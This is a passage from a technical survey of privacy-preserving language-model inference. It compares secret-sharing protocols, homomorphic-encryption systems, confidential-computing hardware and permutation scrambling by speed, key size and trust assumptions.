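SIGMA has a separate hand-written protocol for each non-linear function, with its own comparisons and keys. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaces these with a program that turns a description of any such function into at most two key evaluations. One gives the results of all the comparisons the function needs, and the other selects the coefficients of the right polynomial piece, which the parties then evaluate on their shares.

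| Model | Tokens | Online time, SIGMA | Online time, FuseFSS | Reduction | Keys, SIGMA | Keys, FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.42 s | 1.07 s | 24.7% | 15.3 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 6.33 s | 5.12 s | 19.1% | 81.8 GB | 65.7 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.92 s | 8.93 s | 18.2% | 146 GB | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.48 s | 10.62 s | 14.9% | 175 GB | 160 GB |

The gains are smaller on the larger models, where the keys shrink by only 8 or 9 per cent. FuseFSS mainly speeds up the functions it rewrites. On GPT-2, the exponentials and reciprocals in softmax ran 4.7 times as fast, but the search for the largest score ran only 1.2 times as fast. The matrix products take about as long in both systems.

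Ma and colleagues also had to prevent a leak through the size of the keys. In the small table above, the negative numbers occupy two blocks of columns, 0 to 3 and 9. With a mask of 5, they would occupy one block, 0 to 4. A key that stored one entry per block would therefore be larger for some masks than for others. Since both parties know the opened value, anything they learned about the mask would also reveal something about the hidden number. FuseFSS prevents this by padding all keys for the same function to the same shape. In a test of a single GELU step, the padding raised the evaluation time from 0.26 to 1.01 ms.

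### Making keys without a dealer

The two parties can generate the keys themselves, but the usual methods need an exchange of messages at every level of the tree. In *KORD*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the best earlier protocol and found that each party sent about 80 KB, in hundreds of messages, to make one key for 16-bit inputs. A 128-token pass of Llama2-7B applies SiLU to 45 million numbers, so even with one such key per number, each party would have to send 3.6 TB.

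KORD gives each party a special-purpose chip. The two chips verify each other once, when the owners install them, and agree on a shared secret. To make a key pair, each party passes its share of the secret threshold to its own chip, which encrypts it. The parties exchange the encrypted shares in a single round, with messages of 4 to 16 bytes. Each chip then combines the shares, computes both keys and gives its owner only one.

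This reduces the communication needed to make keys by a factor of at least 7,600. Each party also gets its keys from a chip on its own premises, so hundreds of gigabytes of keys no longer have to be sent over the network. Peng and colleagues project a rate of 12.75 million keys per second for 32-bit inputs, based on the circuit's layout. At that rate, making one key for each of Llama2-7B's 45 million SiLU values would take 3.5 seconds, but each value needs more than one key, so the total would be longer.

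The main test used ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Key generation fell from over 96 per cent of the total running time to 11.9 per cent. A language model needs far more keys, so the result may not carry over directly.

KORD replaces trust in a dealer with trust in two chips. Each chip briefly holds the secrets of both parties, and anyone who physically opens either one can expose all the keys and masks the pair has made. A hospital using KORD would have to trust a chip in the host's building.

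### Who the third party could be

Pentyala and colleagues suggest that either two independent cloud companies or the model's owner and an independent organisation could run the two servers. In PUMA, the client and the host can act as two of the three servers, so they need only one outsider. SIGMA's dealer could be a company that both sides trust to generate random numbers and that never receives a prompt.

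All these arrangements depend on the non-collusion assumption, that the parties do not pool what they know. In PUMA, any two servers that pooled their knowledge could read the prompt, the answer, every intermediate value and the model's weights. In SIGMA, the dealer knows all the masks, and both computing parties know the opened values. A host that obtained the masks could therefore subtract them and read the prompt, and a client that obtained them could work out the weights. If the client instead gives its shares to two servers, those servers can also recover the prompt without the dealer by combining their shares.

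A semi-honest party may keep everything it receives, so two parties' records could be combined years after the query through a merger, a break-in or a court order, even if the parties never intended to collude. A court that can order one company to preserve its users' chats could presumably order a second company in the same country to do the same. Choosing companies in different countries would make this harder. A dealer can reduce the risk by deleting the masks as soon as it has delivered the keys, before any prompt exists, but the client cannot check that it did.

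Huang and colleagues expect the risk of being caught to deter a host from tampering. That risk deters collusion less, because two parties can follow every step correctly and combine their records afterwards, and nothing in the messages would reveal this to the client.

### Parties that break the rules

PUMA, SIGMA, FuseFSS and KORD all assume semi-honest parties. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, describe how a malicious host could attack such systems by reusing an old mask, swapping data after a check or adding errors to its shares. Adding errors can reveal information as well as spoil the answer. For example, the host might add an error that changes the answer only if a hidden number is positive. If the client then complains or repeats the query, the host learns the number's sign.

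The usual defence against tampering is to attach a tag to every number. The tag of $x$ is $\Delta x$, where $\Delta$ is a secret number that neither party knows, and the parties hold shares of both $x$ and the tag. To avoid detection, a host that adds 1 to $x$ must also add $\Delta$ to the tag, and it can only guess $\Delta$. Xue and colleagues use three independent tags, which makes a successful guess extremely unlikely. Each party then stores four numbers for every value instead of one.

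They estimate the overhead for BERT-base on a local network with a performance model, not a full system:

| System | Material delivered in advance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer, semi-honest parties | 17.1 GB | 18.8 s |
| Dealer, malicious parties | 37.6 GB | 43.9 s |
| Trusted module at each server, semi-honest parties | 0.1 GB | 1.42 s |
| Trusted module at each server, malicious parties | under 0.001 GB | 3.83 s |

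By these estimates, protection against a malicious party multiplies the time by 2.3 with a dealer and by 2.7 with trusted modules. Across the models Xue and colleagues studied, the factor for trusted modules ranges from 2.5 to 3.5. The modules sit beside the GPUs and make the keys there, so the keys don't have to be delivered. But the modules have access to the prompt, so its privacy depends on the hardware.

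Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that protects against malicious behaviour. They report that its online speed on BERT and GPT-2 matches or exceeds that of several semi-honest systems, including BOLT and BumbleBee. The comparison excludes preparation time, and BOLT and BumbleBee work without a third party. The results suggest that using a third party can save enough time to offset the time spent on checks against tampering. Those checks cannot detect collusion between parties that follow the protocol.

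## Fully homomorphic encryption, where the server computes alone

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the client encrypts the prompt, sends it to the host and later decrypts the answer. The host does all the computation on encrypted data it cannot read. This takes a single round of communication, and the client can go offline while it waits. No third party takes part, so the prompt's privacy does not depend on two companies not sharing their records. However, the host's computation takes thousands of times as long as inference on an unencrypted prompt, and often much longer.

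### Three operations on packed numbers

Most FHE systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, typically 16,384 or 32,768 of them, each in its own slot. The host can only add two lists slot by slot, multiply two lists slot by slot, or rotate one list, which moves every number by the same number of places (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*).

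These operations are enough for matrix products. Suppose the host wants to compute

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix},$$

where it knows the matrix but has the vector (5, 6) only in encrypted form. It takes the matrix's diagonals, (1, 4) and (2, 3), wrapping around at the edge. Multiplying the first by the vector gives (5, 24). The host then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the second diagonal, which gives (12, 15). The two results add up to (17, 39), the correct answer. A weight matrix in a language model has thousands of diagonals, and rotations are slow, so many papers in this field are about arranging the numbers to need fewer of them.

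The host needs evaluation keys to rotate a ciphertext or multiply two of them, and the client makes these keys and sends them beforehand. The keys do not let the host decrypt anything, but they are large. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 20.45 GB of keys for BERT-base with 128 tokens. Uploading that much at 100 megabits per second takes 27 minutes, but the client can reuse the keys. Each user has different keys, and the GPU needs them in memory, so an 80 GB card can hold the keys of at most three users.

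The data grows too. Gong and colleagues calculate that the vectors for 1,024 tokens take up about 2 MB unencrypted and 1.3 GB encrypted. The host does not encrypt the weights, but encoding them for multiplication makes each 16-bit weight about 110 times as large.

### Levels and bootstrapping

Like the two-party systems, CKKS multiplies a fraction by a fixed scale and stores it as a whole number. The host then has to divide by that scale after each multiplication. The arithmetic is modulo a very large number, and each division shrinks that modulus by the same factor. After a fixed number of multiplications, the modulus is too small for another. The number of multiplications remaining is the ciphertext's level.

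Only successive multiplications count. A thousand products computed side by side use one level, while computing $x^8$ by squaring three times uses three.

When the levels run out, the host has to bootstrap the ciphertext. It switches back to a large modulus, which leaves an unwanted multiple of the old, small modulus in every number, and then removes these multiples with a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder. Bootstrapping itself uses up levels. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which it uses 14 levels and leaves 13 for the model. One bootstrap takes 368.4 ms on an H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

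### Non-linear functions as polynomials

Because the host can only add and multiply, it has to replace softmax, GELU and the normalisations with polynomials. BOLT, the two-party system, splits GELU into pieces, so a fourth-degree polynomial is accurate enough for the middle one. Choosing the piece for each input requires comparisons, which under CKKS are themselves long polynomials. Kanpak and Unat instead use a single polynomial of degree 47 for the whole range. Evaluating it takes at least six successive multiplications, because each can at most double the degree and five reach only $x^{32}$.

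The polynomial's degree depends on the width of the input range and how much error the model tolerates. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound in which the degree needed grows in proportion to the width of the range. A few extreme values can therefore slow the computation for all inputs, since the host cannot see which slots contain them.

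Llama models do produce such extreme values, especially for the first tokens of a text and in certain positions of each vector. Sylph, the system in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026), uses two remedies that Fan and colleagues also describe. It puts a fixed, public opening before every prompt, so the extreme values occur in tokens the host can process without encryption. It also multiplies the weights by matrices that spread large values across many positions. The host can do most of this multiplication in advance, without changing what the model computes.

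Softmax needs an exponential and a division. Fan and colleagues reduce the range by starting with smaller scores and then using the identity

$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i=\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

For scores of 2 and 0, the host would first compute the softmax of 1 and 0, which gives 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each square by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the exact softmax of 2 and 0. Two rounds of squaring and dividing are enough in most layers of Llama-3-8B, but the last layer needs five.

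According to *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an accurate softmax takes at least 20 levels: 8 for the exponential, 11 for the division and 1 for the final multiplication. The MOAI system bootstraps partway through, after adding up the exponentials. The sums fit in one ciphertext, whereas the exponentials occupy many. This one bootstrap cuts the depth of the main computation from 20 levels to 10, and the matrix products before it run faster because they can use smaller ciphertexts.

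A function's depth therefore affects the running time far more than the arithmetic in its polynomial does. When MOAI ran BERT-base on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, bootstrapping took 228 of the total 284 seconds, while softmax took 2.2 seconds and GELU took 3.3 seconds.

### One token in AR-HE

Until recently, FHE systems could process a prompt but not write an answer unless the client chose each token. Kanpak and Unat's AR-HE, published in October 2026, keeps the whole loop on the host. They ran it on GPT-2 small, where each ciphertext holds the vectors of 16 tokens. To generate a token, the host does the following:

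1. It runs the encrypted vectors through the model's 12 layers.
2. It multiplies the final vector by a weight matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The scores fill four ciphertexts.
3. It turns the scores into a list with a 1 for the highest and a 0 for all the others.
4. It multiplies this list by the table of token vectors, which leaves the vector of the chosen token.
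5. It uses a mask to put that vector in the next free position of the encrypted text, ready for the next step.

Step 3 avoids comparisons by repeatedly increasing the largest number's share of the total. In a simplified example, each round squares the numbers and divides them by the sum of the squares. After three rounds, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.983, 0.017 and 0.001. If the two highest scores are very close, the small errors in CKKS can make this step select the wrong one.

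In step 4, plain inference would read one 768-number row of the table. The host cannot tell which row to read, so it uses all 38.6 million numbers. This adds relatively little to the running time, since a step would need just 18 fewer bootstraps with a vocabulary of 65 tokens.

The host keeps a copy of each encrypted list from step 3 and sends them all to the client at the end. The client decrypts them to find out which tokens the model generated.

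### From 11,751 bootstraps to 1,072

In a direct implementation, one GPT-2 token took 4,715 seconds on an H100. Kanpak and Unat reduced this in three steps, measured here with 33 tokens of context:

| Version | Bootstraps per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Direct implementation | 11,751 | 4,715 s |
| Skipping unused results | 10,023 | 4,059 s |
| Combining ciphertexts before bootstrapping | 2,535 | 1,331 s |
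| Encrypted KV cache | 1,072 | 544 s |

The first saving in computation comes from attention, where the mask discards every score between a token and a later one. Token positions are public, so the host can skip computing those scores.

The second comes from repeated values. After the host computes an attention score, the same number fills every slot belonging to that head, so a few dozen different numbers occupy thousands of slots. AR-HE packs several such ciphertexts into one, bootstraps it once and separates them again.

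The third comes from the encrypted KV cache. AR-HE stores the cache at exactly the level that attention needs, and in the tests the host never had to bootstrap it.

The host bootstraps a ciphertext whenever the next stage needs more levels than remain. Levels depend only on the model's structure and the length of the text, so the number of bootstraps is known before the run starts. With the cache, Kanpak and Unat's formula for GPT-2 comes to

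$$B = 8LC + (21+10K)L + 52,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ the number of ciphertexts that hold the text, and $K$ the number of pieces into which the feed-forward block is split. For $L=12$, $C=3$ and $K=4$, this is 288 + 732 + 52 = 1,072. The term with $K$ accounts for 480 of them, and these are all for GELU. Each piece needs one bootstrap before the polynomial, eight inside it and one after it.

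At 368.4 ms each, 1,072 bootstraps take about 395 of the 544 seconds. Even if they took no time, a token would still take about two and a half minutes. A second GPU helps little, because most bootstraps depend on earlier ones. On nanoGPT, a smaller model, two or four GPUs shortened a step by only 11 to 13 per cent.

The host took 4,630 seconds to process a 32-token prompt and produce the first token of the answer. That figure seems to leave out some savings reported elsewhere in the paper, where skipping unused results and combining ciphertexts reduce the prompt's time by 81 per cent. This would bring it to about 900 seconds. A 16-token answer takes about three and a half hours, including the reported 4,630 seconds. AR-HE's overhead factor for delay is about 109,000 even when compared with plain inference on Llama-3-8B, a far larger model that needs at least 5 ms per token.

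### Leaving the choice of token to the client

The client could choose the tokens itself. The host would send it the encrypted scores, and the client would decrypt them, pick a token and send back that token's encrypted vector. Kanpak and Unat estimate that this would save the host about 24 seconds per token, only 2.2 per cent of its time, and that the client would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. They based the estimate on a version that lacked the cache and averaged 1,086 seconds per token. The same saving would be a little over 4 per cent of the 544-second step.

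The client would have little to do during those hours, since it would receive a message only every 18 minutes. Staying online that long would be a nuisance for a phone, but an organisation's server is always online. The client would also see when the answer was complete, whereas AR-HE cannot detect the stop token. If the agreed limit is 100 tokens and the answer ends after 20, the AR-HE host spends another 12 hours computing tokens that the client throws away.

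Security is a better reason to keep the choice of tokens on the host. Decrypted CKKS values contain small errors that depend on the secret key, and a host that learns enough of them may be able to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat's proof therefore requires that the client never act on a decrypted value in a way the host can observe. The client would break this rule by choosing tokens or by asking a follow-up question based on the answer. The known remedy is to add random noise to the decrypted values, but this requires a firm bound on the errors, which the paper does not provide.

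Otherwise the guarantee resembles the one Huang and colleagues give for their system. The host learns the length of the prompt and the number of tokens requested. A malicious host could return a wrong answer without the client noticing. The proof also covers only attacks by classical computers, and a host could store ciphertexts for years in the hope of breaking them.

Kanpak and Unat used random weights, so their tests don't measure the quality of the text. They compared the encrypted model's output with the same model's unencrypted output. On nanoGPT, the tokens matched 24 times out of 24 for one prompt, 16 out of 16 for another and only 5 out of 8 for a third. The first prompt was among the best of the 20 they tried. They traced one mismatch to a single bootstrap in softmax, whose error was too large for the small number it was refreshing.

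### Reading a Llama prompt in 94.5 seconds

TurboFHE, which You et al. published in November 2026, runs a much larger model in less time, but it only processes the prompt, a step called prefill. For 128 private tokens on Llama-3-8B, prefill took 94.5 seconds on one H100, 59.9 on two, 35.9 on four and 25.3 on eight. Eight GPUs were 3.7 times as fast as one but used more than twice as much total GPU time.

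You et al. took the encrypted computation from Sylph and changed how the GPUs run it. Their program times each operation, then searches for the best way to divide the work. It can give different ciphertexts to different GPUs or split a single ciphertext between them. When a ciphertext is split, the GPUs must exchange data often, so splitting helps only when the connections between them are fast. On eight RTX 4090 gaming cards, the program runs each bootstrap on one card because dividing it would make it slower.

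Kanpak and Unat estimate 0.44 hours per generated token for the same model with a cache, but that figure is not comparable with these times. They did not run Llama-3-8B, which does not fit on one of their GPUs without the cache. They calculated that a step needs 4,260 bootstraps and multiplied that by 368.4 ms per bootstrap, leaving out all other work. Their step would also choose a token and feed it back into the model, whereas TurboFHE stops once it has the final vectors for the prompt.

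The bootstraps also differ greatly in speed. You et al. measured 18.8 ms for one on an H100, a twentieth of AR-HE's time. At that speed, 4,260 bootstraps would take 80 seconds instead of 26 minutes. The two implementations use different settings, so one cannot simply replace the other, but much of the apparent difference between the systems probably comes from this operation. Kanpak and Unat took their bootstrap settings unchanged from NEXUS, an earlier system, and expect faster components to speed up AR-HE.

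A faster bootstrap would not solve the problem of long texts, because the number of bootstraps grows with the length of the context. With Llama-3-8B, each AR-HE ciphertext holds only four tokens, and each additional ciphertext adds 256 bootstraps to a step. With 2,048 tokens of context, the formula gives about 133,000 bootstraps per token, which would take 13.6 hours at 368.4 ms each.

Sylph handles longer texts by encrypting only part of them. According to Fan and colleagues, it processed a 4,096-token input to Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 cards, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted. The host ran inference on the unencrypted tokens and used the resulting KV cache for the encrypted part. This would suit a private question about a published law, although the host would learn which law. It would not help a company that wants to ask about a confidential contract.

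### What the other systems changed

NEXUS was the first system to run a transformer under FHE without the client's help during the computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that its reported time is the sum of separately measured operations. These operations arrange the numbers in the ciphertexts in incompatible ways, and the total omits the time needed to convert between the arrangements.

THOR completed a full run on BERT-base without changing the model. It stores matrices by their diagonals and puts many diagonals in one ciphertext. MOAI arranges the data in each step so that the next step can use the result directly. It also puts numbers to be added together in the same slot of different ciphertexts, so adding them needs no rotation. This reduced the rotations for matrix products from 22,224 to 9,648 and removed another 2,448 from softmax and layer normalisation.

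The following times are for a 128-token text on BERT-base, all on A100 GPUs:

| System | Main change | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| THOR | complete run with the original model | 602 s |
| Powerformer | simpler functions and a retrained model | 345 s |
| MOAI | fewer rotations, 256 texts at once | 284 s |
| TurboFHE, using THOR's method | faster GPU programs | 24.6 s |

MOAI's figure is an average over 256 texts, which the GPU processes together in about 20 hours. No answers are available until the whole batch finishes. Lim and colleagues add that all the texts in such a batch must use the same key, so they have to come from one client or from users who share a key. The first and last rows use the same encrypted computation, so the difference between them comes from the software.

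*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) focuses on decoding, when the single new token's vector fills only a small part of a ciphertext's slots. The system fills the empty slots with copies of the vector, so that one multiplication can use many diagonals of the weight matrix. It also stores the KV cache so that the host can add new tokens without rearranging the old ones.

With Llama-3-8B and 512 tokens of context, Cachemir takes 1.61 minutes per token on an A100. Yu and colleagues got this figure by adding up the times of separate parts, so it may leave out the time to move hundreds of gigabytes of encoded weights into the GPU's 80 GB of memory. The cache for 1,024 tokens takes up about 17 GB, compared with 0.13 GB in unencrypted inference. Cachemir does not choose tokens under encryption, so the client would have to choose them.

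Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, is an open-source implementation of Llama-3-8B. When they adapted THOR's method to a model of this size, they found that the host spent nearly half its time arranging and encoding weights. Each encoded weight fitted only one position in one ciphertext, so a layer needed 425,984 encoded weights. Themis arranges the numbers so that the host can reuse encoded weights for several ciphertexts. In one layer, this cut the encoding time from 30.3 to 1.1 seconds. A full prefill of 128 tokens on an H100 took 366.4 seconds, compared with 1,651.9 for the adapted THOR.

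In a typical layer of Themis, bootstrapping took 2.3 of 11.1 seconds, or 21 per cent, compared with 59 per cent in Cachemir and 80 per cent in MOAI. One reason for Themis's lower share is that its ciphertexts start with 37 levels, so they need bootstrapping less often, but their larger size slows every other operation.

Fan and colleagues also tested how precise the polynomials have to be. They added random errors to the non-linear functions of an ordinary Llama model and found that SiLU tolerated errors about 80 times as large as earlier systems allowed. This made it possible to use lower-degree polynomials, which cut the time for SiLU from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds per layer. Without encryption, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.67 for the original model and 12.79 with either the higher-degree or the lower-degree polynomials. The paper doesn't report perplexity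 under encryption. It reports only one encrypted test prompt, for which the model produced the expected next token three times out of three.

### Changing the model, and the remaining gap

Some researchers change the model to suit the encryption. Powerformer replaces parts of softmax and layer normalisation with simpler functions and retrains the model. *PowerSoftmax* proposes replacing the exponential in attention with a power. Squaring a number takes one level, compared with seven or eight for computing an exponential by repeated squaring. But the host then has to train and maintain a separate model for private queries, as it would with DegreeSpar's approximations that need less computation.

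*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 CKKS systems for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Only 20 per cent of the implementations both encrypted the whole prompt and ran a standard model without retraining or altering it. A system's speed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it changed or left unprotected. The review proposes a standard form for reporting these details.

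Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than plain inference. They consider the problem of non-linear functions solved in principle, since polynomial versions keep most of the accuracy even in Llama-3-8B. But they still find the method impractical for many uses where a person waits for the answer.

TurboFHE's prefill takes close to 20,000 times the 5 ms minimum for one user, which fits this estimate. In a busy data centre, where each read of the weights serves many users, the arithmetic for a 128-token prompt takes about 2 ms of GPU time. Relative to that 2 ms, the computational overhead is a factor of about 46,000.

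### Dedicated chips

Chips designed for FHE might narrow the gap. GPU makers have put much of their effort into multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, whereas CKKS needs exact arithmetic on large integers and constantly moves large ciphertexts and keys in and out of memory. The effect of this difference is visible in tests by You and colleagues, where Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, finished the Llama prefill in 85.3 seconds, faster than the H100. It reads memory at half the speed but can do more than three times as many integer operations per second.

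Researchers have published many designs for FHE hardware. A paper by You and colleagues cites custom chips such as BTS and ARK, both from 2022 and tested in simulation, and designs for reconfigurable chips such as FAB and Poseidon, from 2023. Kanpak and Unat describe the field's accelerators as "real or simulated" and note that they carry out the same stages of computation as GPU programs. None of the language-model times above comes from a dedicated chip.

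A dedicated chip would have to speed up the whole computation. If it sped up only AR-HE's bootstraps, the time per token could fall by a factor of 3.7 at most. To cut the Llama prefill from 94.5 seconds to one second, the chip would have to be about 95 times as fast as an H100, and the prefill would still be 200 times slower than plain inference.

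## Trusted hardware and scrambled activations

Homomorphic encryption is slow because the host's processors have to compute on encrypted numbers. Two other methods keep inference close to its normal speed. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the processor compute on the readable prompt but prevents the machine's operators from seeing it. Scrambling schemes send the host the model's internal vectors in a secret order, which unmodified GPU software can process. With a TEE, the client has to trust a chip maker, and with scrambling, the client has to accept that an attacker may be able to undo it.

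### How a TEE locks out the operator

On an ordinary server, every program's memory can be read by the operating system and by the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. Intel's TDX removes this access by running the protected program in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has and detects attempts to alter the contents. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs extend the protection by encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU.

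The client also needs evidence that it is talking to such a machine, and that the machine is running the right program. Remote attestation provides this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The hardware signs the hash and a new public key with a secret key of its own. A certificate from the maker shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
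3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with those of the software versions it trusts.
4. The client encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can read it.

The GPU issues a similar report. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. An approved program that logged prompts would still pass every check, so independent experts must be able to inspect the software.

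### A prompt in Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Under the rules in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, PCC servers may use personal data only to fulfil the request and may not keep any of it after sending the answer, even in debugging logs.

Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks the attestations of the servers that might handle it. It then encrypts the prompt with those servers' public keys, so the machines that pass it along cannot read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address. One of the servers decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, was most impressed by Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version. Users' devices enforce this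 promise by sending data only to servers that run published software.

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would go to Google's data centres, on machines with Nvidia GPUs, Intel TDX and a Google security chip. On these machines, a separate process handles each request's incoming network data, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys. Requests share the inference software, which restarts often to limit how long an intruder could stay in it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

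If the system works as described, Apple would have no old prompts to give a court that demanded them. A TEE can also serve many users, so the operator can batch their requests. Homomorphic encryption prevents batching across users because each user has a separate key.

### Overhead at the chip's edge

The GPU multiplies the model's unencrypted numbers at full speed. The extra work comes from encrypting the data and commands that enter and leave the chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this overhead on B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result.

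| Model | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost, 16 requests at once | Throughput lost, 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | standard | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 1 | standard | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 | patched | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The smallest model lost the most because confidential mode made the GPU wait while the serving software copied each new token back to the processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next step during this copy. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap in any mode, so it lost little. After a patch restored the overlap, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost at most 0.6 per cent with up to 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

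Launching an operation on the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. With a 9-billion-parameter model and another common serving program, a decoding step needed about 185 launches, and the slower launches lengthened it from 4.51 to 6.79 ms. The operator can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of operations and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test with 181 launches, this cut the added time from 141 to 4 per cent. Larger batches also help, because they spread the fixed delay over more tokens.

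Encryption also slows the links between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent, which adds overhead when a model is split across several of them. This affects prefill most, so the percentage loss in throughput is larger for short answers than for long ones. MiniMax lost 14.4 per cent of its throughput at 256 output tokens per request. At 2,048 tokens, different tests of the same setting gave losses of about 1, 3.6 and 4.8 per cent, so small differences in these figures mean little. Running the model on four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5 per cent.

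Loading a model takes much longer, since data enters the GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. A 16 GB model takes about 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3, but the operator only has to load it once. The slower transfer matters more if the server keeps moving weights or KV caches in and out of the GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes PipeLLM, a system that predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts it in advance. PipeLLM reached nearly normal throughput with models of up to 175 billion parameters.

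*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested an H100 in Google's cloud. The GPU produced 17.7 per cent more tokens per second without confidential mode than with it for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21.1 per cent more for a 30-billion-parameter one. Confidential mode raised the average wait for the smaller model's first token from 280 to 341 seconds. Most of the wait must have been queueing, because the test sent ten requests per second to a machine that could complete about 1.5.

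Across both studies, the throughput overhead for real models is a factor of about 1.0 to 1.9, far below the thousands typical of homomorphic encryption. The highest value is for the 9-billion-parameter model when the processor launched every GPU operation separately, without recording any of the sequence. Asad and Grunseid attribute the large losses in their tests mostly to avoidable software settings like this one.

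### What the client still has to trust

A client that relies on a TEE trusts the chip's maker to design it correctly and to protect the keys behind its certificates. It also trusts the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and anyone who can physically reach the machine.

*Meeting in the Middle* (2026), a paper on encrypted inference, cites a 2025 physical attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Genkin and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, observed the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some that sign attestations. Anyone with a signing key could forge an attestation for an unprotected machine, and clients would then send it prompts that its operator could read. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of these products, and AMD said it planned no fix.

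That position is reasonable if the attacker is a remote intruder, but less reassuring if the client wants protection from the host, which owns the building and employs the technicians. Apple tries to reduce this risk by keeping a permanent ledger of the Google machines in its service. It also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent makers for components that could leak user data, so one stolen key should not be enough.

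Attackers may also learn secrets through side channels, such as a program's timing or the order in which it uses memory. Yaluhin (2026) reviewed confidential inference systems and found that every one based on trusted hardware ignored side channels. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop such leaks, and it also holds the host's software to its rules on inspection and staff access.

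### Why a secret order costs almost nothing

Scrambling needs no special hardware. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cases where one company develops a model and another hosts it. The system rearranges the entries of the model's vectors in a secret order, called a permutation, before they reach the host.

Suppose a layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\3&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}23&43\end{pmatrix}.$$

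If the client swaps the vector's entries and the developer swaps the matrix's rows, the result is the same:

$$\begin{pmatrix}7&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\1&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}23&43\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the developer also swaps the matrix's columns, the result is (43, 23), which is scrambled for the next layer. In general, let $\pi$ be the matrix that rearranges the input and $\rho$ the one that rearranges the output. Since $\pi\pi^{\top}$ is the identity matrix,

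$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\top}W\rho)=xW\rho .$$

The developer rearranges the weights once, before giving them to the host. After that, the host does exactly as many multiplications as usual.

The non-linear functions also work without approximation. GELU and SiLU treat each entry separately, so the order makes no difference. Layer normalisation uses the mean and variance, which are the same in any order, and the developer rearranges the layer's learned constants to match. In attention, queries and keys share one secret order, which cancels out when the host multiplies them. Softmax therefore receives the original scores, which the host can also read.

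STIP does not rearrange the tokens themselves, because the host knows the shape of the mask that hides later tokens and could work out the original token order from a rearranged mask.

To use STIP, the client's device looks up the vector for each token, shuffles its entries and sends it to the host. The host runs its usual software, including the KV cache, and returns a scrambled list of scores for the next token. The device restores the order and picks a token, and this exchange repeats for each new token. With LLaMA2-7B at 16 bits, each prompt token becomes 8 KB, so a 1,000-token prompt is about 8 MB instead of 5 KB.

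Yuan and colleagues measured a latency of 31.7 ms with LLaMA2-7B. In a three-month trial with a 70-billion-parameter model, STIP increased latency by 12 per cent. They report no privacy incidents, but they would not have seen one if the host had quietly analysed the vectors.

### What scrambling leaves readable

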